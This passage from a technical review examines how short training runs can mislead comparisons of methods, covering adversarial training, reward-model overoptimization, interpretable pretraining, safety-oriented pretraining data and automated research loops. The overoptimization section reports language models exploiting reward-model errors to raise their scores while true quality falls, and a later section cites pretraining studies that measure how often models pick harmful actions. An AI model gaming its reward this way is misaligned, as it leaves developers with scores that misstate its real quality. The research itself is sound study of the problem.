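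The peak in robustness had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES is a newer method that balances accuracy on ordinary and altered images. Researchers regarded its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 as a substantial improvement on PGD training, but that figure depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% of a finished PGD run. When they stopped PGD training at its best point, its robust error was 42.3% under the attack the TRADES team had used. They conclude that early stopping alone can match the gains of virtually all the newer methods.

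The stopping point also changed the ranking of regularizers. On a smaller network, weight decay and cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, were nearly tied at their best checkpoints, with robust errors of 46.4% and 46.7%. By the end of training, cutout was clearly better, with an error of 48.8% compared with 55.2% for weight decay.

Picking the best checkpoint by its test error makes a method look better than it is, but this bias was small in Rice and colleagues' comparison. Robust error was 46.9% when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, compared with 46.7% when they chose it by test error.

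### A cheap defence that collapses

PGD training is slow because every step of the search needs another gradient. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced the search with a single step of size α, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Researchers had long dismissed FGSM as too weak for training, but it worked when the step started from a random point. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier reached 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 15 epochs, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor. PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts took 17 minutes.

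The method was sensitive to step size. The classifier had a robust accuracy of 46% with a step size of 10/255, but 0% with 16/255. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting because robust accuracy suddenly drops to zero. The network learns to withstand the single-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger attacks. Stopping training before the collapse gave a robust accuracy of 40% at the larger step size.

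The collapse can come after a short test has ended. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) places it at about epoch 13 in an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against the single-step attack rose at the same time, so an evaluation using only that attack would have shown an improvement. The recommended step size of 10/255 avoided the collapse in short runs, but the classifier eventually collapsed when Rice and colleagues trained with it to convergence on their longer schedule. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training.

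A strong attack on a few training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, while detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images. All these results come from image classifiers that are small by current standards, but catastrophic overfitting is still a concern for fast methods. *SORA* (2026) includes FGSM training as a baseline for how well other methods avoid it.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

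Language models can pass a similar peak in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike the program that checked answers in the mathematics runs by Khatri and colleagues, a reward model makes mistakes, which the language model can exploit to raise its score.

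Because collecting enough human judgments would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

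They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new answers and its original ones. The gold reward R, relative to the start, followed these formulas:

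best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

best-of-n: d* = α / (2β), with R = α² / (4β)

reinforcement learning: d* = e^(α/β − 1), with R = β · d*

The gain from best-of-n peaks at some distance d and falls to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

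The formulas also show how the ranking of two reward models could reverse. In an invented example, reward model P has α = 1.00 and β = 0.25, and Q has α = 0.90 and β = 0.18. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold reward with P | Gold reward with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
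| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.05 |

The curves cross where d equals the difference in α divided by the difference in β, which here is 1.43, or about 20 answers per prompt. P peaks at d = 2 (about 150 answers) and Q at d = 2.5 (about 1,400).

The measured coefficients make such a crossing less likely for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew. Two curves with the same α meet only at d = 1, close to the start, where the formula is unreliable. After that, the larger reward model should stay ahead, so a fairly short run should rank reward models of different sizes correctly, although it cannot show where each curve peaks.

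Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and then keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Random errors in the reward model do not explain the decline. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both followed a bell curve, choosing answers with higher proxy rewards would still raise the gold reward on average, though by less than the proxy reward rises.

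*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on a separate set of questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A developer who relied on the proxy score would have seen steady progress in both subjects.

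Direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline appears across alignment methods and model sizes, and with direct methods it can begin before the first pass over the data is finished.

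How far optimization can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain for a simplified problem:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The second part is based on the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of the data cannot find an answer better than the best of those.

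Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The useful K grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by about 4.6. A stopping point chosen on a small preference dataset will therefore still be somewhat too early for a large one. The limit levels off and never falls, so it can be used to estimate when to stop but not how much harm further training would do.

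### Interpretability as a training objective

Most interpretability research analyses finished models, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes interpretability part of pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Before it predicts a token, it expresses its internal state largely as a combination of concepts. Over 33,000 of these have human-readable labels, which the team's software had attached to the training text. The model also learns a larger set of unlabelled concepts for whatever the labelled ones miss. A penalty called the concept independence loss discourages the two sets from carrying the same information, because the labelled concepts would then give an incomplete account of how the model used it.

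The main run covered 1.2 trillion tokens, or 7.5x, and took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 and was 1.907 when pretraining ended. The team had seen no sign of this in its small experiments.

Training length may not have directly caused the rise, because two schedules also changed during the run. The typical share of hidden tokens increased from 20% to 80%, and the training software gave the model the correct concept labels less and less often, so the model had to rely more on its own guesses. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the combination of these changes, but they did only one full run, so the cause remains uncertain.

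There is better evidence that the masking schedule harmed the model's general knowledge. Madsen and colleagues had chosen the schedule because it gave a slightly lower validation loss in a 1-billion-parameter test. In the full run, accuracy on MMLU peaked near the midpoint, when the share of masked tokens reached about half, and later fell by roughly a quarter. The team then trained two copies of the final model for another 10 billion tokens. The copy trained with evenly spread masking rates rose from 29.8% to 41.6% on MMLU, while the copy trained with mostly high rates fell to 28.0%. The high-rate copy did slightly better on mathematics problems, though, at 35.5% against 32.8%.

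A further 150 billion tokens of mid-training lowered the independence loss to 1.546. In this stage, the team evened out the masking, removed the correct labels entirely by the end, and added a second independence penalty, among other changes. The problem was therefore partly reversible, but the result doesn't show which change helped.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the large model's interpretability from small models. They fitted one set of curves using compute alone and another using parameters and tokens as separate variables.

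| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Share of the prediction that passes through concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their labels (1 to 5) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |
| Concept independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |

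Three of the four predictions were close. The independence loss was better than the forecast from compute but much worse than the other forecast, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as better than predicted. Their comparison uses the model after mid-training had changed the penalty and the schedules. At the end of pretraining, the loss was 1.907, which was closer to the forecast from compute and even further from the other one.

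### Safety through pretraining data

Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, about 4x the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of dual-use biology and about as well on unrelated tests.

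The effect persisted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, the longest test the team ran. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. A much shorter test could have missed this difference.

In an earlier, small proof of concept, researchers at Anthropic showed that training on synthetic documents with false information could suppress knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues added such documents near the end of pretraining, they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the models' scores on the topic. They suspect that their documents were not coherent enough and that the models learned to guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. The two projects used different documents and tests, so scale may not explain the different results.

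Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture and another on a version without most discussion of AI. For two more, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team then tested each model on thousands of scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. The scenarios were in two groups, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only the first.

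| Pretraining text | Harmful choices: covered situations | Harmful choices: other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive documents persisted through post-training. After instruction tuning and preference training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture.

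The model trained on the negative documents did worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after both had the same post-training, so a test of the base models alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove.

The team trained each variant only once and did not use reinforcement learning. The questions offered two fixed choices, and choosing between them is much simpler than acting over many steps. Neither Tice and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues compared the same data mixtures at several training lengths, so nobody knows whether the effects would grow or fade over ten times as many tokens.

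The best time to add safety data may also depend on whether the model is fine-tuned later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that base models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Training on safe text alone produced the least safe models. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the models with interventions starting at around 20% did best under standard text generation.

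### How safety outcomes differ from loss

When models train on fresh text, validation loss usually keeps falling as long as training is stable, so it makes sense to compare methods at the end of their runs. If a safety score peaks and then declines, the comparison needs a rule for when to stop training, and different rules can favour different methods, as with weight decay and cutout. The power laws used to forecast pretraining loss also cannot describe a peak.

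Rare behaviours are also much harder to measure than loss. Every token in a test set contributes to the loss, but most answers contain no sign of a rare failure. Suppose that a model trained with method A gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, and one trained with method B does so twice in 10,000. If a team tests each model on 1,000 prompts, then in about 74% of comparisons neither will fail. To pick the safer method nine times out of ten, the team would need about 50,000 prompts for each. This calculation covers only the chance variation between samples of prompts, and retraining with another seed could also change the true failure rate.

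Common behaviours are easier to compare. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the rates were 45% and 51%, and random choice of questions would give this six-point gap a standard error of about 1.4 points. That makes question sampling an unlikely explanation for the gap, but seed noise can't be ruled out without repeated training runs.

A safety penalty can also become too weak or too strong as training continues. The late rise in Steerling-8B's independence loss may be an example. A fixed penalty on reward hacking or overlapping concepts might need a different strength in a longer run, as weight decay does, but none of the safety studies tuned a penalty separately at several run lengths.

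The table separates the lessons that come from experiments on safety methods from those that rest on analogy or calculation.

| Lesson | Basis |
|---|---|
| Safety can peak and then get worse | Measured in adversarial training and reward optimization |
| The stopping point can change which method looks best | Measured in adversarial training |
| Post-training can change the order of pretrained models | Measured once, by Tice and colleagues |
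| A penalty can lose its effect late in a run | Seen in one run of Steerling-8B, while schedules were changing |
| The best strength of a penalty depends on training length | Inferred from weight decay |
| Unfinished learning-rate schedules can mislead comparisons of safety methods | Inferred from optimizer and architecture studies |
| Small tests miss differences in rare failures | Calculated |

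### Where small experiments worked

Short or small experiments have also found real safety effects. In adversarial training, a short run can even produce a better final model than a long one. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs on a complete learning-rate schedule, the final robust error was 53.2%, about the same as at the best point of a 200-epoch run. The number of epochs still mattered, because too few left the model undertrained and too many brought back robust overfitting.

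Gao and colleagues successfully forecast overoptimization. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. This was a modest extrapolation, because d grows slowly with n and rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2. But the team fixed the formula in advance, so the result is more convincing than a good fit to existing data.

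Tice and colleagues found that adding the positive documents late kept most of the benefit. They continued training the finished base model on 1 billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. After post-training, this model made the harmful choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. The difference could be noise. A full pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so a team could test many document collections this way with the compute needed for one full run.

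Madsen and colleagues likewise used a short continuation to fix a problem that appeared after pretraining. Steerling-8B often responded poorly when they amplified a chosen concept to steer its writing. In a 10-billion-token test, they added brief phases that trained the model to respond to such changes. A score combining the concept's presence and text quality rose from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2, with little change on general benchmarks. They then included the same phases in the 150-billion-token mid-training run, where the score rose from 1.02 to 1.15, although other parts of the recipe also changed.

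## How to design a short comparison that holds up

A short comparison better predicts the result of a long run if it shows how the gap between two methods changes with training length. That takes several complete runs of each method, so a team with little compute has to choose its runs in advance.

### Horizons, tuning and seeds

The team should first name the target horizon, the length of the run it wants to predict. One method can be better at 4x and another at 64x, so a comparison without a target has no single right answer. Naming the target early also makes it harder to stop at a length that favours a preferred method. If the measure can peak and then get worse, as robustness can, the team should also decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint.

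Each test horizon should be two or four times as long as the one before. Loss responds to proportional changes in length, so going from 15x to 16x shows almost nothing. Wide spacing also limits the extra compute. Runs at 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x together use less compute than one run at 16x, and runs at 1x and 4x add less than a third to the compute of the 16x run.

Even the shortest run should be long enough to resemble normal training. In the experiments by Meterez and colleagues, warmup took up about 40% of a 1x run. When they chose settings at one length and reused them in longer runs, 4x was the shortest length that worked consistently for both model sizes and both horizon-free schedules.

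Each method needs tuning at two or more horizons, because a single horizon can't show how the best settings change with run length. If the best learning rate is 0.004 at 1x and 0.002 at 4x, a reasonable guess for 16x is 0.001. Both methods should get the same number of trials, and the team should widen the search if the best value lies at the edge of the range. Every run in the final comparison needs its own complete cooldown, since stopping before the cooldown ends can penalize one method more than the other.

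Repeated runs show whether a gap is larger than seed noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the team trains each method n times, the standard error of the gap is

σ · √(2/n)

With the σ of 0.008 from the earlier data-limited experiments, a gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors with about 5 seeds per method, and a gap of 0.005 needs about 20. The team should choose the number of seeds beforehand. If it checks after each of five seeds and stops as soon as the gap passes two standard errors, it will declare a winner between equal methods about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

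A single run gives some indication of which benchmarks are noisy. *Signal and Noise* compared 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in initialization and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more over a run's last checkpoints also varied more between runs. The variation within a run accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in initialization noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. Checking this variation can help a team choose benchmarks before training with several seeds, but it does not replace those runs.

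### Other variables that can change the ranking

Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, lists eight features of an experiment that can reverse a comparison between optimizers, and what researchers should report about each:

| Variable | How it can change the ranking | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | Some methods gain most early and others late | Results at several lengths, including the planned one |
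| Model size | An optimizer's benefit and its extra computation grow at different rates | Results for at least two sizes |
| Batch size | It changes the noise, the number of steps and the reach of the optimizer's memory | Tokens per step and memory settings |
| Schedule | Methods work best with different learning rates during a run | A search for each method, or a reason for sharing one schedule |
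| Weight decay | It controls the size of the parameters and how far an update turns them | A joint search with the learning rate |
| Parameter routing | A second optimizer often handles the vocabulary parameters and can decide the result | Which optimizer handles which parameters |
| Numerical precision | Rounding harms some optimizers more than others | The number format of each operation |
| Software | Communication and matrix calculations can change which method is faster | A breakdown of the time per step |

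Wen, Semenov and their colleagues measured reversals that directly support the first five rows. For the last three rows, Xu relies more on plausible mechanisms than on measured reversals. The software row matters only if the team compares running time as well as loss.

Batch size needs particular care, because small tests often use smaller batches than the final run. An optimizer's memory setting β counts steps, so the same β covers fewer tokens when the batch is smaller. To keep the memory constant in tokens when the batch size changes from B to B′, Xu uses

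β′ = β^(B′/B)

For a batch four times as large, a β of 0.98 becomes about 0.92. The memory window then falls from 50 steps to about 13 but covers nearly the same number of tokens.

### Reporting a shrinking gap

A plot of the loss gap against horizon, on a logarithmic scale, shows whether the lead was growing, while final losses at the longest horizon show only which method won. The token multiplier, the ratio of the tokens the two methods need to reach the same loss, also shows the trend. To calculate it at the longest horizon, the team can find where the new method first matched the baseline's final loss. This needs no extrapolation, whereas the baseline may never reach the new method's final loss.

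Suppose a new method leads by 0.060 at 1x, 0.030 at 4x and 0.015 at 16x. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of run length predicts that the method will be 0.010 behind at 64x. The line misses the measured gaps by at most 0.005, which seed noise could explain. But if the gap keeps halving, the method will still be 0.0075 ahead at 64x. The gap would halve this way if the method always matched the baseline trained on about 1.4 times as many tokens, and the baseline's distance from its loss floor halved with each fourfold increase in length, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10.

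A sensible rule for such cases is to claim a winner only at the lengths tested, unless every simple curve that fits the gaps within the noise gives the same winner at the target length. The write-up should give the gap, its standard error and the multiplier at each length. Here the team could write: "The new method led at every length up to 16x, but its lead fell from 0.060 to 0.015, so we do not know which method is better at 64x." A steady multiplier would be a good reason to run a longer test, while a multiplier falling towards 1 would make a reversal more likely.

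### Branching and averaging

One way to save compute is to train at a constant learning rate and branch off a separate cooldown for each training length. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* estimates that this would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla experiments from 5.59 × 10^23 operations to 2.36 × 10^23. The estimate assumes four closely spaced lengths, from 10 to 25 tokens per parameter, and cooldowns over the last 10%. Wider spacing saves less because the longest run already uses most of the compute. With 20% cooldowns at 1x, 4x and 16x, branching uses as much compute as 17 runs at 1x, compared with 21 for separate runs, a saving of only 19%.

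All the branches share one peak learning rate, although the best rate usually falls as runs get longer. This favours a method whose best rate changes little. The branches also share their initial parameters and early batches, so an unlucky start affects the results at every run length. The gaps between methods can then form a smooth trend that would not appear with a second seed.

Averaging the weights of a run with a constant learning rate avoids the need for cooldowns. Each average requires memory for another copy of the model, and Meterez and colleagues kept five. Averaging can leave an error of about 0.005, which is acceptable for comparing methods that differ by 0.05, but not for optimizers as close as Muon and Soap at 8x.

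In the experiments with branched cooldowns, fixed averaging windows of at most 2,500 steps worked best. Xu warns that a long window can mix models too different to average well. One method may also benefit more from averaging than another, so the team should check the ranking with real cooldowns at one or more horizons.

### Successive halving

When there are many candidates, successive halving spends most of the compute on the promising ones:

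1. Train every candidate to a short horizon, with a complete schedule.
2. Rank the candidates by validation loss.
3. Drop the worse half.
4. Double the horizon and train the remaining candidates again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one candidate is left.

The table gives invented losses for eight candidates, starting at 1x. Losses in brackets belong to runs that the search never makes.

| Candidate | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
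|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | 3.28 | 3.19 | (3.12) |
| B | 3.41 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| C | 3.42 | 3.30 | (3.21) | (3.14) |
| D | 3.43 | 3.29 | (3.18) | (3.10) |
| E | 3.44 | (3.31) | (3.20) | (3.11) |
| F | 3.45 | (3.29) | (3.15) | (3.06) |
| G | 3.47 | (3.34) | (3.24) | (3.16) |
| H | 3.50 | (3.37) | (3.27) | (3.19) |

Successive halving reduces eight candidates to A, B, C and D at 1x, to A and B at 2x, and to B at 4x. Each round uses as much compute as eight runs at 1x. With a final run of B at 8x, the total is equivalent to 32 runs at 1x, compared with 64 for training all eight candidates to 8x. But F, which starts slowly and is eliminated at 1x, would have finished 0.02 ahead of B. Crossing curves like these also made successive halving less reliable in tests by Yan and colleagues.

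Starting at 2x would have kept F in the comparison. The top four at 2x would be A, B, D and F, the top two at 4x would be B and F, and F would win at 8x. This uses 48 units of compute, still a quarter less than training every candidate in full.

Noise also affects the cut. D survives at 1x by only 0.01, less than the typical difference between two runs of the same method. If the team kept every candidate within two standard deviations (about 0.023) of the cut, E and F would survive the first round.

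### Spending 100 units of compute

Suppose a small safety team wants to compare two training methods for a target of 64x. It has 100 units of compute, and one unit trains its model to 2x. It could train one pair to the target, or three pairs to each of three shorter horizons. Either way, it sets aside 36 units for tuning.

| Use | Long pair | Three horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning at 1x, 8 settings per method | 8 | 8 |
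| Tuning at 4x, 7 settings per method | 28 | 28 |
| Final runs | 64 (one per method at 64x) | 63 (three per method at 1x, 4x and 16x) |
| Total | 100 | 99 |

With a seed noise of 0.008, the plans can detect the following:

| Question | Long pair | Three horizons |
|---|---|---|
| How large must a gap be to exceed two standard errors? | 0.023 at 64x | 0.013 at each horizon |
| Is the gap changing? | Only a rough indication from the tuning runs | Yes, if it changes by 0.018 between 1x and 16x |
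| How large is the seed noise? | Unknown | Measured |
| Does something go wrong after 16x? | Visible, but could be one unlucky run | Not visible |

In a hypothetical reversal, the older method leads by 0.030 at 1x and 0.015 at 4x, ties at 16x, and trails by 0.015 at 64x. The long pair would rank the two methods correctly about 91% of the time, but the gap would exceed two standard errors only about 25% of the time. The three-horizon plan would detect the shrinking lead about 90% of the time.

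A straight line through the gaps from the three shorter comparisons would predict the gap at 64x with a standard error of 0.010, slightly less than the 0.011 of the long pair. However, that standard error is valid only if the trend is straight, and adding seeds would not fix the error if it isn't. The long pair measures the gap at 64x directly, and it is the only plan that could reveal a late collapse like those in fast adversarial training.

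For most teams, a mixture would be better. Three runs per method at 1x and 4x use 15 units, which leaves 49 for a single pair at 49x. In the same example, this plan also detects the change in the gap about 90% of the time, at a length much closer to the target. It relies on seed noise being about as large at 49x as at the shorter lengths. In all three plans, the longest runs use settings extrapolated from 1x and 4x, so poor tuning could still affect the result.

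These figures are for loss. For a safety score, the team may have to measure the seed noise itself, and it must also allow for error from its choice of prompts.

### Automated selection on very short runs

Automated research loops depend heavily on short comparisons. In a typical loop, a language model proposes a change to the training code, tests it briefly, keeps it if the result improves, and then tries another.

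One such loop is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy used to improve nanochat, his small language-model project. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the loop tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and kept about 20 that lowered validation loss. If the tests ran one after another, they took about four minutes each. The changes also cut a 24-layer model's "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time a machine with eight H100 processors needs to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 evaluations.

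Gains from runs of a few minutes carried over to a run of nearly two hours. The model also grew, so this does not test training length alone, and the combined figure could hide some changes that had stopped helping. Selecting from 700 attempts can also let through changes that looked helpful only by chance. If every change were useless and had a 3% chance of looking helpful, about 21 would pass. The improvement on the larger model makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole list. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the loop found a group of parameters the developers had left unregularized. A regularizer chosen in a four-minute run may need a different strength in a longer one.

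A method developed in very short training runs can also work in much larger ones, as Muon did. Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cautions that gains on such a small model may not carry over to large ones and that the public record omits failed attempts, so Muon's success does not show how often methods from short runs carry over.

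A fixed time limit also favours methods that learn quickly. The blog The New Guard describes 33 five-minute experiments with autoresearch, seven of which led to improvements. All seven changes made the model learn faster within the limit, while deeper models lost because they completed fewer steps. Deeper image classifiers overtook wider ones in long runs, so deeper models could also win here if the runs were extended.

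*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports gains of 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59% on three tasks, all at the fixed compute budgets the agents had optimized for. Part of the largest gain came from fitting more training tokens into the budget. A speed improvement like this should carry over to longer runs more reliably than a learning rate tuned for a short one.

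*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports direct reversals when an agent moved to a harder problem. The agent ran about 100 experiments on image classifiers over ten weeks, changing one thing at a time. The table shows how three regularizers changed accuracy, in percentage points, before and after the move.

| Regularizer | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
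|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stochastic depth | −0.46 | +0.60 |

The smallest of these differences could be noise, and the reversals are weak evidence about training length because the dataset and the model both changed. But the agent had carried over its old settings without checking them, and it retested them only after the researchers told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each change helped and retesting the most important changes when those conditions change. A loop that selects changes using five-minute runs could retest them by occasionally training the full recipe for longer, then repeating that longer run with each accepted change removed in turn. For 20 changes, that takes 21 long runs per seed.
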